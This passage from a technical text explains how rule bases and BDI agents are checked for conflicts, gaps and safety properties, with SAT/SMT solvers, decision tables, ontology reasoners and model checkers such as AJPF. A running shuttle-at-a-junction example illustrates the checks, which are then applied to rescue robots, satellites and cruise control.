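The symbol ↔ means "exactly when". With one-way arrows, the solver could make "go" and "stop" both true on an empty road and report a conflict that no rule had caused. The engineer asks the solver for a permitted input that makes go ∧ stop true to look for conflicts, and one that makes ¬go ∧ ¬stop true to look for gaps.

A SAT (satisfiability) solver answers such questions for statements that are either true or false. Here, the conflict question reduces to officer ∧ (red ∨ person). The solver has to set *officer* to true. It can then set *red* to true, which satisfies the rest, and it returns a case with a red light and an officer waving the shuttle on. The engineer can exclude that case and run the solver again until no conflicts are left.

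If there is no conflict, the solver proves it. Under the repaired rules, the shuttle receives both commands only if all four of these formulas are true:

- ¬person
- officer ∨ ¬red
- person ∨ red
- person ∨ ¬officer

The first two are the conditions for "go" and the last two are the conditions for "stop". The first formula makes *person* false. The third then requires *red* to be true, and the fourth requires *officer* to be false. This makes the second formula false, so no input produces both commands. The solver has ruled out all eight situations without trying them one by one. For three inputs a table is just as quick, but 30 yes/no inputs have more than a billion combinations. Solvers can often handle rule bases of that size, though some problems still require too much computation.

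Rules about numbers need an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which combines this kind of search with arithmetic. Suppose one rule stops the shuttle if a person is less than 20 metres away, and another makes it go if the person is more than 15 metres away. An SMT solver would find the conflict and return an example, such as 17 metres. A plain SAT solver would treat the two conditions as unrelated, so it would also report a gap where both are false, although no distance is both at least 20 metres and at most 15.

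Expert-system researchers asked the same question before modern solvers existed. Preece's *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems* describes two programs that could follow conflicts through chains of rules. Lockheed's EVA started with conclusions that experts had declared incompatible and worked backwards to the inputs that would produce all of them. KB-Reducer, from AT&T Bell Laboratories, worked forwards and recorded the smallest sets of inputs that led to each conclusion. For the shuttle, it would record {red} and {person} for "stop" and {officer} for "go". Nobody has ruled out red and officer together, so it would report a potential conflict. Boeing ran a later version of KB-Reducer on seven of its own systems and found a variety of faults.

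For the airline's refund policy, the question becomes whether the rules both grant and refuse a refund to any possible passenger.

### Finding the rules at fault

Dozens of rules may fire on an input that produces a contradiction. To narrow the search for the error, engineers look for a minimal conflicting subset, which is a set of rules that contradict one another on that input but would stop doing so if any one of them were removed.

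A simple way to find a minimal conflicting subset is to remove each rule in turn and rerun the solver. Suppose the light is red, an officer is waving and a person is ahead. Without R1, the other two rules still conflict, so R1 stays out. Removing either R2 or R3 then leaves a single rule and no conflict, so both are kept and the result is {R2, R3}. Starting with R3 instead gives the other minimal subset, {R1, R2}. Many solvers can also return a conflicting subset directly, called an unsatisfiable core, but it isn't always minimal.

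R2 is in both subsets, so changing it alone would remove every conflict. The engineers could restrict it to a green light with nobody ahead, but once the default "go" is in place, the officer's signal would never change what the shuttle does. The chosen repair leaves R3 unchanged and adds an exception for people to R2 and one for officers to R1. A minimal conflicting subset identifies rules that cannot all stay as they are, but the engineers still have to decide which one to change.

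### Decision tables and ontologies

A decision table lists rules as rows and inputs as columns, with a dash where an input's value does not matter. The repaired junction rules take four rows.

| Person ahead | Officer waves | Red | Command | Situations covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | – | – | stop | 4 |
| no | yes | – | go | 2 |
| no | no | yes | stop | 1 |
| no | no | no | go | 1 |

Two rows overlap unless at least one column has "yes" in one row and "no" in the other. Every pair of rows here differs in this way, so no situation matches two rows. The rows cover 4 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 8 situations, so none is missing. This count is reliable only if the engineer has first ruled out overlaps. The original three rules cover four situations each, which adds up to twelve because they overlap, yet they miss the open road.

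*An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System*, by Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, describes a checker that used tables to check the rules of ONCOCIN, a program that advised doctors on cancer treatment. ONCOCIN's rules followed a standard format, so the checker could find common errors automatically while the developers were still building the knowledge base. According to Preece, the 1982 checker is generally believed to be the first verification tool of its kind.

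Tables grow quickly, so a list of every missing row can be too long to read. COVER, a later checker from Concordia University and Bell Canada, reports the smallest missing combinations first and skips the larger ones that contain them. It also combines only inputs that already occur together in a rule or a chain of rules. This removes many meaningless cases but can hide a real gap. If no rule connects ice with a steep slope, COVER may never report that the vehicle has no rule for icy hills.

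In an ontology, a contradiction often takes the form of a class that cannot have any members. Take these five statements:

- Every ambulance is an emergency vehicle.
- Every emergency vehicle may pass a red light.
- Every hospital shuttle is an emergency vehicle.
- Every hospital shuttle is a passenger service.
- No passenger service may pass a red light.

Any hospital shuttle would be both allowed and forbidden to pass a red light, so no hospital shuttle can exist. But the five statements are satisfiable together, because they are all true in a world without hospital shuttles. Checking the whole set for satisfiability therefore misses the problem, as it did with the junction rules. An ontology reasoner instead checks whether each class could have a member.

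The reasoner can list a minimal set of statements that makes a class empty. Here the set contains every statement except the one about ambulances. One mistake can empty many classes, because every subclass of an empty class is also empty. If the ontology has a class for electric hospital shuttles, the engineer should therefore repair the more general class first. Standard ontology reasoners are less useful for finding gaps. If nothing in the ontology settles whether trams may pass a red light, the reasoner treats the answer as unknown and does not report a fault.

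### How many flags are real errors

The best evidence on what such flags are worth comes from five expert systems built for practical tasks. In 1994, Preece and Shinghal, in *Foundation and Application of Knowledge Base Verification*, reported what COVER found in them. The systems diagnosed faults in a NASA backpack for astronauts and in Bell Canada's equipment, recommended adhesive tapes, diagnosed neurological conditions and planned care for patients in the UK. Their developers had already tested all five and delivered them to users. Menzies and Pecheur tabulate three of the kinds of flag:

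| Flag | Number of flags | Real errors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsumed rule (a broader rule makes it redundant) | 73 | 14 | 19% |
| Missing rule | 75 | 33 | 44% |
| Circularity | 24 | 20 | 83% |

Two of these rows don't fit well with other accounts of the same study. The table has no missing-rule flags for Bell Canada's system, but Preece and Shinghal describe one there that turned out to be harmless. The total of 75 is therefore probably too low, and the true share of errors is probably below 44 per cent. The circularity figure is more doubtful. All 24 flags come from the care-planning system, but Preece's later summary in *Building the Right System Right* lists only four circularities for that system. Preece and Shinghal also name circularities among the three kinds of flag that least often pointed to an error, which is hard to reconcile with 83 per cent.

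Whether a subsumed rule is an error depends on how the system is written. All five that COVER flagged in the tape adviser were errors, but only 5 of the 59 it flagged in Bell Canada's system were. Bell Canada's developers had deliberately placed specific rules before general ones, and the engine used the first rule that fitted. For example, a rule for four lit alarm lamps came before a rule for three of the same lamps, so the engine gave the right advice when all four were lit. COVER flagged the pair because it had no information about the ordering. Preece and Shinghal still consider the arrangement risky, because essential knowledge is hidden in the order of the rules, where a later maintainer might not notice it.

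The harmless gap COVER found in the same system was a missing rule for the case in which the fuse had not blown and replacing it had not solved the problem. The designer could see at once that this case could never arise, because nobody replaces a fuse that hasn't blown, but the rules did not exclude it.

Other flags exposed clear mistakes. In the NASA system, one rule required a control to be off while the gyroscope was on, a combination that the engineers had declared impossible, so the rule could never fire. The condition should have read "on". In the care-planning system, one rule concluded that a homeless patient was not going home. Another concluded that all questions about the home, including "going home", were irrelevant for such a patient. Each rule would probably have looked correct to a person reading it alone, but together they gave the same question two incompatible answers,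 "no" and "irrelevant".

Preece and Shinghal found the simplest checks the most useful. These look for conditions that nothing can make true, conclusions that nothing uses and inputs that no rule mentions. A misspelled word can cause one of these faults, because a rule that concludes "profesor" cannot trigger a rule whose condition is "professor". The checks take little computation, and the faults they found were often real errors.

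A subject expert has to review each flag and decide whether the case can arise, whether the omission was deliberate and, if two rules conflict, which should take precedence.

The five systems worked despite their faulty logic, and *Assessing Responses to Situated Cognition* suggests this was because everyday use never exercised it. That may be a good reason not to spend an expert's time on flags in a tape adviser, but it is a much weaker reason for a vehicle, which will eventually meet rare situations, as Deep Space One did.

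Few experiments have measured how many faults these checks miss. Preece's *Evaluating Verification and Validation Methods in Knowledge Engineering* reviews several in which researchers planted faults in a rule base and counted how many each method found. In the experiment least favourable to these checks, a simple checker found 19 to 38 per cent of the faults, depending on the stage of development at which the researchers had introduced them. Tests based on the system's required functions found 62 to 92 per cent. But the system had only 41 rules, few enough for exhaustive testing, and the checker could compare rules only in pairs.

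In an experiment on two systems for nuclear power, groups with a checking tool found almost twice as many faults as groups that only read the rules, in 18 per cent less time and with half as many false alarms. Groups that used an improved version of COVER found 59 per cent of the planted faults.

Another experiment used a system of 207 rules for diagnosing aerospace faults. The researchers combined a checker for redundancy and conflict, a checker for missing rules and a program that generated test cases. The three tools together found at least 61 per cent of the faults in each of three faulty versions of the system. Fewer than 29 per cent of the detected faults were found by more than one tool, so each tool found faults that the others missed. Preece warns that three versions of one system are too few for statistical confidence.

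Many of the remaining faults are probably rules that are wrong but don't conflict with anything, like the greenhouse rule that closes the vent in hot weather. Finding them requires checking the system's behaviour against separate requirements.

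## Model checking the decisions of a symbolic agent

A static check covers one situation at a time, so it cannot show how a decision in one situation leads to the next. A model checker follows these steps automatically. An engineer gives it a model of the system, an environment model (a description of what the surroundings may do) and a property to check. The model checker then searches every state that the system and its surroundings can reach together. If any run violates the property, it returns a counterexample, which is a sequence of states showing how the violation occurs. Otherwise, the property holds throughout the model.

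Checking recorded behaviour is a smaller task. *Composable Verification Pipelines for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mendez and Brännström, 2026) describes a tool that takes a finite run, written as an alternating list of states and actions, and tests each step against rules such as "this action causes that effect under these conditions". The tool always finishes, but its verdict covers only the runs it receives.

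### The shuttle's 16 states

In the repaired junction rules, a person ahead takes priority over an officer's wave, and the wave takes priority over a red light. Each state of the model records these three inputs and whether the shuttle is moving. These are four yes/no values, so there are 2⁴ = 16 states. The shuttle is initially stopped, and the inputs can have any values.

The rules determine one part of the next state, because the present command decides whether the shuttle will be moving:

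moving′ = ¬person ∧ (officer ∨ ¬red)

The prime marks the value at the next step. The environment model determines the other values and lets any inputs follow any others. The light can change at every step, and a person can appear suddenly. Each state therefore has eight successors, one for each combination of inputs, and the model has 16 × 8 = 128 transitions. The shuttle can reach all 16 states.

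The first property, P1, is that the shuttle never moves with a person ahead. It fails in four states, since the light and the officer can take any values while a person is ahead of the moving shuttle. The shortest counterexample has two states:

| Step | Red | Officer waves | Person ahead | Shuttle | Command |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | no | no | stopped | go |
| 1 | no | no | yes | moving | stop |

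The road was open when the shuttle decided to go, and a person appeared while the command was taking effect. A counterexample can mean that the rules are wrong, that the property is too strict or that the environment model allows too much. The rules are not wrong here, because a person can appear after any decision to go, so any rule that ever lets the shuttle go would produce the same counterexample.

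Suppose the engineers add the assumption that nobody steps out in front of a moving shuttle. This removes the 24 transitions that lead into the four bad states. The shuttle can then reach only the other 12 states, and P1 holds in all of them.

P2 requires the shuttle to be stopped one step after a person is seen, and it holds without the extra assumption. In all eight states with a person ahead, the first rule gives the command "stop", so all 64 transitions out of these states lead to a stopped shuttle.

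The same model can show the consequences of the flaws in the original three rules. An engineer first has to decide what the shuttle does when the rules produce two commands or none. Suppose it may follow either of two conflicting commands, and carries on as before if it gets none. P2 then fails when an officer waves the shuttle towards a person. P3, which requires the shuttle to keep moving if the way keeps opening, also fails because a shuttle parked at a green light on an empty road never receives a command to leave.

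### Searching for a cycle

To check P1, a program only has to look at each reachable state, and for P2 it has to look at each transition. Other formulas in linear temporal logic concern whole endless runs and need a more general method. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* outlines the automata-based method behind tools such as Spin and NuSMV:

1. Negate the property.
2. Translate the negation into a Büchi automaton. This is a finite machine that reads a run one state at a time and accepts it if the machine can pass through an accepting state infinitely often. Here it accepts exactly the runs that violate the property.
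3. Combine the automaton with the model. Each state of this product is a pair, one state from the model and one from the automaton, and the two advance together.
4. Search the product for an accepting cycle, which is a loop that contains an accepting state and that some run can reach from the start.

If the search finds such a loop, the path to it and the loop itself form the counterexample. If it finds none, every run satisfies the property. The search can check endless runs because the product is finite, so any endless run must visit some pairs infinitely often.

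The negation of P2 is F (person ∧ X moving), which means that at some point a person is ahead and the shuttle is moving at the next step. A three-state automaton can recognise this. It starts in the first state and can stay there or, whenever a person is ahead, pass to the second. It can pass from the second state to the third, accepting state only if the shuttle is moving, and it then stays there for ever. The product could have 16 × 3 = 48 pairs, but the search reaches only 24. In 16 of them the automaton is still in its first state. In the other eight it is in its second state, but the shuttle is stopped, so it can go no further. No run reaches the accepting state, which proves P2.

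Checking a liveness property requires searching for loops. If the property is G F moving (P3 without its condition), the search finds a violation in which a person blocks the shuttle forever. The loop is a single state that can follow itself, in which a person is ahead and the shuttle is stopped. The rules command "stop" in five stopped states in total, and the shuttle can switch between these states forever.

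The environment model allows this because it permits every change of inputs but guarantees none. A fairness assumption excludes runs in which something possible never happens. The fairness assumption in P3, G F open → G F moving, is that the way is open infinitely often, with a green light and nobody ahead. A violation now needs a loop in which the way is open at least once and the shuttle never moves. The way is not open in any of the five states, and when it is open the shuttle moves at the next step, so no such loop exists and P3 holds.

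The exact wording of a fairness assumption matters. Suppose the engineers assumed only that the light is green again and again, and that the road is clear of people again and again. The model checker would find a loop of two states:

- The light is green and a person is ahead.
- The light is red, nobody is ahead and no officer is waving.

This run satisfies both assumptions, but the conditions they describe never hold at the same moment, so the shuttle waits forever. This would happen if a steady stream of people crossed only while the shuttle had a green light.

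### How a BDI agent carries out its plans

The shuttle's next move depends only on its current inputs. A BDI agent's state also includes its beliefs, goals and half-finished plans. *Model Checking AORTA* (2015) lists the parts of an agent built with the Agent Infrastructure Layer toolkit: a belief base, goals, plans, intentions, sometimes rules for deducing further beliefs, and a reasoning cycle that works on all of them.

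Dennis and Farwer, in *Gwendolen*, present a BDI language that they developed partly to test how this toolkit works with a model checker. A Gwendolen plan has three parts, written "trigger : guard ← body". The safety agent in *Safe-ROS*, which can stop an inspection robot in a nuclear store, consists of a single plan:

`+too_close : {True} ← stop_moving, +stopped`

The plus sign means that the agent gains a belief, so the plan is triggered when the agent comes to believe that an obstacle is too close. The guard is a condition on the agent's beliefs or goals, and here it is always true. The agent then executes the body, first sending the command to stop and then adding the belief that it has stopped.

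In a larger program, several plans may share a trigger, and their guards determine which apply. The interpreter adds the chosen plan's body to the agent's intentions as a stack of things to do. These can be motor actions, changes to the agent's beliefs, or new goals that trigger further plans. The interpreter also polls the sensors regularly, so the agent can gain new beliefs before it finishes a plan. An agent with an achievement goal keeps trying applicable plans until it believes it has reached the goal.

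Sometimes more than one plan applies. *Encoding BDI Syntax with Theories in Event-B* (Xu, Rivière and colleagues, 2026) describes a rover that drives along a chain of waypoints. When its power is low, the language lets it choose either to drive on or to visit a charging station first. Each drive between waypoints takes the battery from high to low or from low to empty, and the rover fails if its battery is empty before it arrives. A test in which the rover recharged would pass, but an exhaustive search also checks the run in which it drives on.

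### Running the agent's own code on every branch

One of the earliest methods for checking BDI agents translated their programs into Spin's input language. According to *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024), this required a special variant of the agent language AgentSpeak, and the checking was inefficient. Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) avoids the translation by running the agent program itself. The Gwendolen program runs in an interpreter written in Java, which runs on Java PathFinder, a modified Java virtual machine. Wherever execution could continue in more than one way, Java PathFinder saves the state and explores one branch, then returns to the saved state and explores the next.

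Luckcuck and colleagues point out that AJPF checks the code the agent will later use in operation. AJPF runs this check beforehand, so it doesn't slow the agent down.

To give the program inputs, engineers write a small Java environment that supplies beliefs at random, such as "a person is here" or "no person is here". Java PathFinder treats each random choice as a branching point and explores every outcome, so the check covers all the values that the environment can produce. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes a similar method for agents that contain a language model. Engineers treat the model as an oracle that may give any of several answers, and the search follows each one.

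Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2014), in *Practical verification of decision-making in agent-based autonomous systems*, define the logic in which engineers write properties for AJPF. It adds five operators to temporal logic. ("Goal" is spelled out here because G already stands for "always".)

| Operator | True if |
|---|---|
| B f | the agent believes f or can deduce it from its beliefs |
| Goal f | f is one of the agent's goals |
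| I f | f is a goal and the agent has selected a plan that can achieve it |
| A f | the last action to change the environment was f, and this agent took it |
| P f | f is true in the environment that the program runs in |

The operators can be combined. For example, B found → F (B free ∨ I free) means that if a robot believes it has found a trapped person, it will eventually either believe that the person is free or intend to free them.

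AJPF has no "next" operator, so an engineer could not state the shuttle's P2 in it. *Safe-ROS* met this limit too. It required the robot to stop *immediately* when it detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres, but the property AJPF checked, G (B too_close → F B stopped), sets no deadline.

That check may also have been vacuous. In the published listing, the environment supplies the belief "stopped" at random but never supplies "too close". Unless another part of the program supplies "too close", the agent's only plan never starts during the check, which alone makes the property true. This plan is short enough for a reader to see that it would satisfy the property anyway, but in a program with dozens of plans, an omission like this could hide a real fault.

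### A search-and-rescue robot

Dennis and colleagues first tried the method on a robot that searches a grid of squares for a person buried after an earthquake. The robot's goal is to be able to leave the area. It moves to an unchecked square and, if it sees nobody there, records the square as empty and moves on. It may leave once it has found the person or believes that every square is empty. In the very simple environment model, the robot either sees a person or does not each time it checks its sensors.

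The first property was that whenever the robot believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found the person or that the area is empty:

G (B can_leave → (B found ∨ B area_empty))

AJPF proved this for four sizes of grid, on a laptop of the time.

| Squares in the grid | Seconds taken | States searched |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 31 | 52 |
| 16 | 98 | 87 |
| 25 | 288 | 132 |
| 36 | 846 | 187 |

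From the smallest grid to the largest, the number of states grew 3.6-fold but the time grew 27-fold. Dennis and colleagues attribute this to the interpreter. To decide whether the area is empty, the robot reasons over all the squares with Prolog-style rules, and Gwendolen executes such rules slowly.

A second robot lifts the rubble. Dennis and colleagues could not prove that it eventually believes the person is free, because it keeps lifting until its sensors report that the rubble is clear, and in some branches that never happens. They proved instead that once the lifter believes it knows where the person is, it eventually intends to free them or believes that they are free. The check explored 41 states and took 23 seconds. By also assuming that the sensors eventually report clear rubble whenever the lifter intends to free someone, they proved that a message from the searcher leads the lifter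 to believe that the person is free.

Proofs about the two robots can also be combined. AJPF proved that the searcher reports anyone it finds (52 states, 18 seconds) and that the lifter acts on such a report (28 states, 7 seconds). If messages always arrive, these results imply that the lifter will believe the person is free whenever the searcher believes it has found someone. Checking the same conclusion on both robots together took 254 states and 78 seconds.

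### Satellites and cars

The robots were small demonstrations. Dennis and colleagues also checked a program that steers satellites into formation, which its developers had not written with verification in mind. The developers had already tested it in simulation, using a "gremlin" program designed to break hardware, and on physical models they could push off course by hand.

A separate program turned the satellite's sensor data into beliefs for the agent, such as "thruster x is broken" or "close to the middle position". Dennis and colleagues used the program's code to list every belief it could produce. During the check, the agent received a new random selection of these beliefs after each action. Information could therefore change much faster than in the tests, and the check exposed situations the agent couldn't handle. In one, the agent received a report of a newly broken thruster after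 it had already aborted a manoeuvre. In another, it repaired a thruster by switching fuel lines, then received a report that the thruster was broken again. The team added plans for these cases.

When no thrusters were broken, AJPF took 12 seconds and 33 states to prove that the agent eventually believes it is holding its position. The proof assumes that a request for a route always produces one, and that following the route always leads the agent to believe it has arrived. Dennis and colleagues wrote such assumptions into the property itself, as P3 does with its fairness assumption, so anyone who reads the theorem can see them, whereas assumptions in the code of an environment model are easier to overlook.

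This openness makes checking harder, because each assumption makes the automaton larger. When any of the three thrusters could break, AJPF proved that the agent eventually believes either that it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken. The check took 16,609 states and 1 hour 19 minutes. A stronger property, that the agent repairs the fault and still gets into position, needed two more assumptions for each thruster. With all three thrusters, AJPF could not build the automaton in a reasonable time. Dennis and colleagues instead checked a version in which only one thruster could break, which took 2,754 states and 9 minutes.

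Their third case was a car with adaptive cruise control. Loos and colleagues had already used a theorem prover to show that cars cannot collide if they accelerate only when a formula, based on position, speed, braking and reaction time, gives a safe distance. Dennis and colleagues wrote an agent that also tries to reach the speed limit, and proved that it still follows this rule:

G (A accelerate → B safe)

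They proved a similar property for changing lanes under the UK Highway Code. Their environment included a driver who brakes and accelerates at the same time, which a faulty sensor could report. Together, the two proofs support the claim that the car avoids collisions, provided that something else ensures "safe" is calculated correctly.

Program model checking is slow because a real program executes many more instructions than a simplified model does. Engineers can shrink the search, but Xu and colleagues are preparing to replace it with proof in Event-B, a modelling language with tools for proving that every step of a system preserves a stated condition. Earlier proof-based work covered simple agents whose plans contained only actions. Xu and colleagues have encoded the full syntax of a richer language whose plans can also set sub-goals, run side by side and recover from failure. The encoding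 supports some reasoning about beliefs, but it does not yet describe how an agent executes its plans, so it cannot yet replace AJPF for checking properties such as those of the satellites.

### Right decisions and true beliefs

All of these proofs concern what an agent does given its beliefs. Dennis and colleagues chose this limit deliberately, arguing that nobody can guarantee an autonomous system's effects on the world, but one can guarantee that the agent never deliberately chooses what it believes to be unsafe. People judge human pilots similarly, since a pilot can make the right decision on the information available even if an instrument turns out to be faulty.

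Formally, they replace G ¬bad (nothing bad ever happens) with G B ¬bad. They paraphrase the second formula as "the agent never believes that something bad happens", but that would be G ¬B bad, which can be weaker. An agent with no belief about whether something bad happens satisfies G ¬B bad but not G B ¬bad. An engineer who wants the agent to confirm that the road is clear before it sets off needs a formula that requires that belief.

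A keynote paper by Dennis divides the process into steps. Software turns sensor data into beliefs, the agent makes a decision, a control system executes the command, and something happens in the world. The paper's example agent has two rules, to stop if it believes there is an obstacle and to follow a path if it believes there is a path. A model checker tries all four combinations of beliefs and can show that whenever the agent believes there is an obstacle, it will *try* to stop.

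The other links need separate evidence. In *Safe-ROS*, the agent adds the belief "stopped" as soon as it sends the command, so the property would hold even if the brakes failed. *Safe-ROS* uses another tool, Dafny, to prove that a stop request replaces every speed command with zero. The software for this link runs in Python, so the proof covers a handwritten model of it. The researchers also moved obstacles into the real robot's path in a laboratory, and it stopped every time.

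Further assumptions can turn a result about beliefs into one about facts. AJPF proved that if the rescue robot never believes it sees a person, it eventually believes it has visited every square. To conclude that the robot really finds the person, Dennis and colleagues needed three assumptions:

- The robot believes it sees a person exactly when they are in the same square.
- It believes it is in a square exactly when it is there.
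- The person stays still.

Without the third, the proof fails, because the person could keep moving to squares that the robot has already checked.

The shuttle's model can separate belief from fact in the same way. If each state records both whether a person is ahead and whether the sensor reports one, the model grows to 32 states, and the rules use only the report. P2 still holds if "person" means a reported person, but if it means a real one, P2 fails in the 6 states where a person is ahead, the sensor reports nobody and the command is "go".

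P2 holds again if we assume that the sensor never misses a person, even if it often reports people who are not there. P3 depends instead on false alarms. If a sensor never misses a person but gives a false alarm every time the way is open, the shuttle endangers no one, yet never moves unless an officer waves it through a red light.

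## Keeping the state space small enough to search

The shuttle's model has only 16 states because it has four yes/no values. Each additional yes/no value doubles the number of states. An agent with 20 yes/no beliefs has about a million possible states (2²⁰), and one with 40 has about a trillion. A program that examines a million states per second would finish the smaller search in about a second and the larger one in 13 days. With 60 beliefs, it would need more than 36,000 years. Engineers call this growth "state explosion", and it is the main limit on model checking.

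Numeric variables make the problem worse. Altitude in whole feet from 0 to 40,000 and speed in whole knots from 0 to 500 give 40,001 × 501 = 20,040,501 pairs, before the model includes any beliefs or goals. Running components in parallel also multiplies their states, so two agents with a million states each have a trillion joint states.

A search often runs out of memory before it runs out of time, because it has to record the states it has visited. A trillion states of 40 bits each take up about 5 terabytes. *Techniques for Distributed Reachability Analysis with Partial Order and Symmetry based Reductions* (2009) attributes most of the trouble to states no longer fitting in main memory, so that the computer spends its time fetching data from disk. Spreading the search over several machines therefore helps more by adding memory than by adding speed.

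These figures are upper limits, because a system usually reaches only a small part of its state space. The search-and-rescue robot's 36 squares could be marked empty or not in 69 billion combinations, but the model checker reached only 187 states. For all four grids the count is five states per square plus seven, which suggests that the robot checks the squares in a fixed order. Many model checkers take advantage of this by searching on the fly, which means they start from the initial state, build only the states they reach, and stop at the first violation. As Menzies and Pecheur point out, a search too large to finish can still find errors this way, although it cannot show that there are none.

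### How hard the questions are

Complexity theory describes how the cost of answering a question grows with the size of the question in the worst case.

| Question | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|
| What follows from a set of Horn rules in one given situation? | Time proportional to the total length of the rules |
| Can a set of propositional formulas all be true together? | NP-complete: nobody knows a method that is fast in every case |
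| Is an argument in first-order logic valid? | No procedure can answer every case, however long it runs |
| Does a finite model satisfy a formula of linear temporal logic? | Time proportional to the size of the model, but exponential in the length of the formula |
| Is there a plan that reaches the goal, if all facts are yes/no? | PSPACE-complete: probably even harder than NP-complete |

A rule is in Horn form if its condition is a list of facts that must all be true and it has at most one conclusion. "If an officer waves, go" has this form, but "if the light is not red, go" does not. With Horn rules, a program can start from the known facts and fire each rule whose condition is met until nothing new follows. Each rule needs to fire only once, so this takes little computation. Checking whether any permitted situation leads to a contradiction is generally a propositional satisfiability problem,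 which is much harder.

NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions are easy to check. An NP-complete problem is one of the hardest in the class, in the sense that a fast method for it would give a fast method for all the others. PSPACE contains every problem that a program can solve with a modest amount of memory, even if it takes exponential time. The length of the plan alone can make planning take that long. The Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs has a short description, but its shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves.

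Temporal model checking can take much more computation than the table suggests, because the model itself may be enormous. *Model Repair via Symmetry* (2022) notes that the model's size is generally exponential in the number of concurrent processes. Formula length matters less because most properties are short, but it can still be decisive when engineers write many assumptions into the property, as happened with the satellite with three breakable thrusters.

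One well-known belief about these costs fell in October 2026. The standard NP-complete problem is 3-SAT, which asks whether a formula made of many clauses can be true, where each clause joins three variables or their negations with "or". The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, stated that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm whose running time is roughly

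2^O(n log log n / √log n)

and published a machine-checked proof. Anthropic then released a refutation of its own. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the theorist Lance Fortnow sets out the consequences. Researchers had used the hypothesis to show that many other problems are hard, for example that no method for finding a group of k mutual friends in a network is much better than trying every group of k people. Those conclusions have lost their support, though they may still be true.

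The refutation does not settle whether P equals NP, that is, whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check can also be solved quickly. That question was still open in December 2026, when Fortnow, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), advised readers not to expect AI to answer it soon. The new algorithm also yields no new results for some other NP-complete problems, such as finding the shortest tour through a list of cities.

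The new algorithm makes no difference to an engineer with a rule base either. If the logarithms are to base 2 and the constant hidden in the O is 1, the exponent is still as large as n at 65,536 variables, and it falls to half of n only at about 10⁷⁷ variables. Practical SAT solvers use conflict-driven clause learning. When a set of choices leads to a contradiction, the solver works out which choices caused it and adds a clause that rules out that combination for the rest of the search. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat this method.

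Large checks can finish quickly despite the worst-case results, because real models have structure. Most ways of shrinking a search exploit some part of that structure. Menzies and Pecheur divide the work of model checking into writing the models, running the checker, and re-writing the models until a run finishes with a useful result. A smaller model takes less computation to check, but shrinking it adds to the re-writing, and a careless cut can remove the fault the engineer is looking for.

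### Abstraction and false alarms

Abstraction replaces detailed values with a few categories. Suppose an aircraft's rules and the property under test depend only on whether the aircraft is below 10,000 feet and whether it is faster than 250 knots. These two thresholds reduce the 20,040,501 pairs of altitude and speed to four: low or high, combined with slow or fast.

The difficult part is defining the transitions between categories. An aircraft in the category "high" may still be high one step later or may have become low, depending on its exact altitude, which the abstract model no longer contains. The safe approach is to allow a transition between two categories whenever at least one detailed state in the first has a transition to one in the second. Every run of the detailed model then has a counterpart in the abstract model, so if nothing bad can happen in the abstract model, the same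 is true of the detailed one. But the abstract model also contains runs that are impossible in the detailed model, and these cause false alarms.

The shuttle can show how a false alarm arises. Suppose it approaches a light that stays red, covering 5 metres in each step, and measures its distance to the stop line in whole metres. Once it is less than 20 metres away it brakes, covers another 5 metres during that step, and then stands still. The property is that it never passes the line. An engineer replaces the distance with three categories: far (20 metres or more), near (0 to 19 metres) and past. The model checker returns this counterexample:

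| Step | State in the abstract model | Distances in that category | Distances possible on this run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | far, moving | 20 m or more | 20 to 24 m |
| 1 | near, moving | 0 to 19 m | 15 to 19 m |
| 2 | past the line | below 0 m | 10 to 14 m |

The abstract model allows the last step because "near" includes distances such as 3 metres, from which another 5 metres would take the shuttle over the line. But when a moving shuttle first becomes "near", it is still at least 15 metres away. Replaying the run with real distances shows that the alarm is false, because the shuttle stops at least 10 metres short of the line.

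The replay also shows the engineer how to repair the abstraction, by splitting "near" at 5 metres into "approaching" (5 to 19 metres) and "close" (0 to 4 metres). From "far", a moving shuttle can reach only "approaching", where it brakes and stops after 5 more metres, at or before the line. The shuttle never reaches "close" while moving, so it never passes the line and the property holds. Tools can repeat this cycle of checking, replaying and splitting automatically, a method called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. If the shuttle covered 25 metres per step, the replay would succeed and the error would be real, because a shuttle starting 20 metres away would cross the line before its braking rule applied.

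Requirements that something eventually happens cause another kind of false alarm. An aircraft descending from 40,000 feet stays "high" for many steps, so the abstract model contains a loop from "high" to itself. A model checker will then report that the aircraft may never get low. The engineer has to add the assumption that a descent ends.

A false alarm wastes time, but a missed error is worse. Engineers can miss errors when they simplify the model by removing possibilities instead of adding them, for instance by assuming that the distance sensor is always exact. A clean result then doesn't cover every situation the real shuttle will meet.

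### Removing parts, orders and duplicates

Slicing keeps only the parts of a program or model that can affect the values in the property. Suppose the shuttle's software also tracks ten yes/no facts about its doors, lights and heating. The full model then has 2¹⁴ = 16,384 states. P2 requires the shuttle to stop one step after a person is seen. None of the ten facts appears in the rule that decides whether the shuttle moves, so a slice for P2 has only the original 16 states.

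Checking a slice can give the wrong result if the list of dependencies used to make it is incomplete. For example, an open door might cut power to the motor through a switch in the wiring, a dependency that doesn't appear in the software. P3, the requirement to keep moving when the way keeps opening, would then pass on the slice even though a jammed door could keep the real shuttle parked for ever. A heating routine that never finishes could also keep it parked, undetected by the slice, if the routine runs in the same loop as the driving rules. Slicing also saves little in a program where most parts read and write the same beliefs.

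Partial-order reduction deals with actions that can happen in any order. If ten sensors each update a separate belief, the updates can happen in 3,628,800 orders, which pass through 1,024 different states. All the orders end in the same state, so a model checker can follow just one of them, through 11 states. The actions must be independent, meaning none of them can prevent another or change its effect. Whether the property holds must also not depend on the order or on the number of steps in between. P2 contains the operator X ("next"), so checking it with this reduction could give a wrong result.

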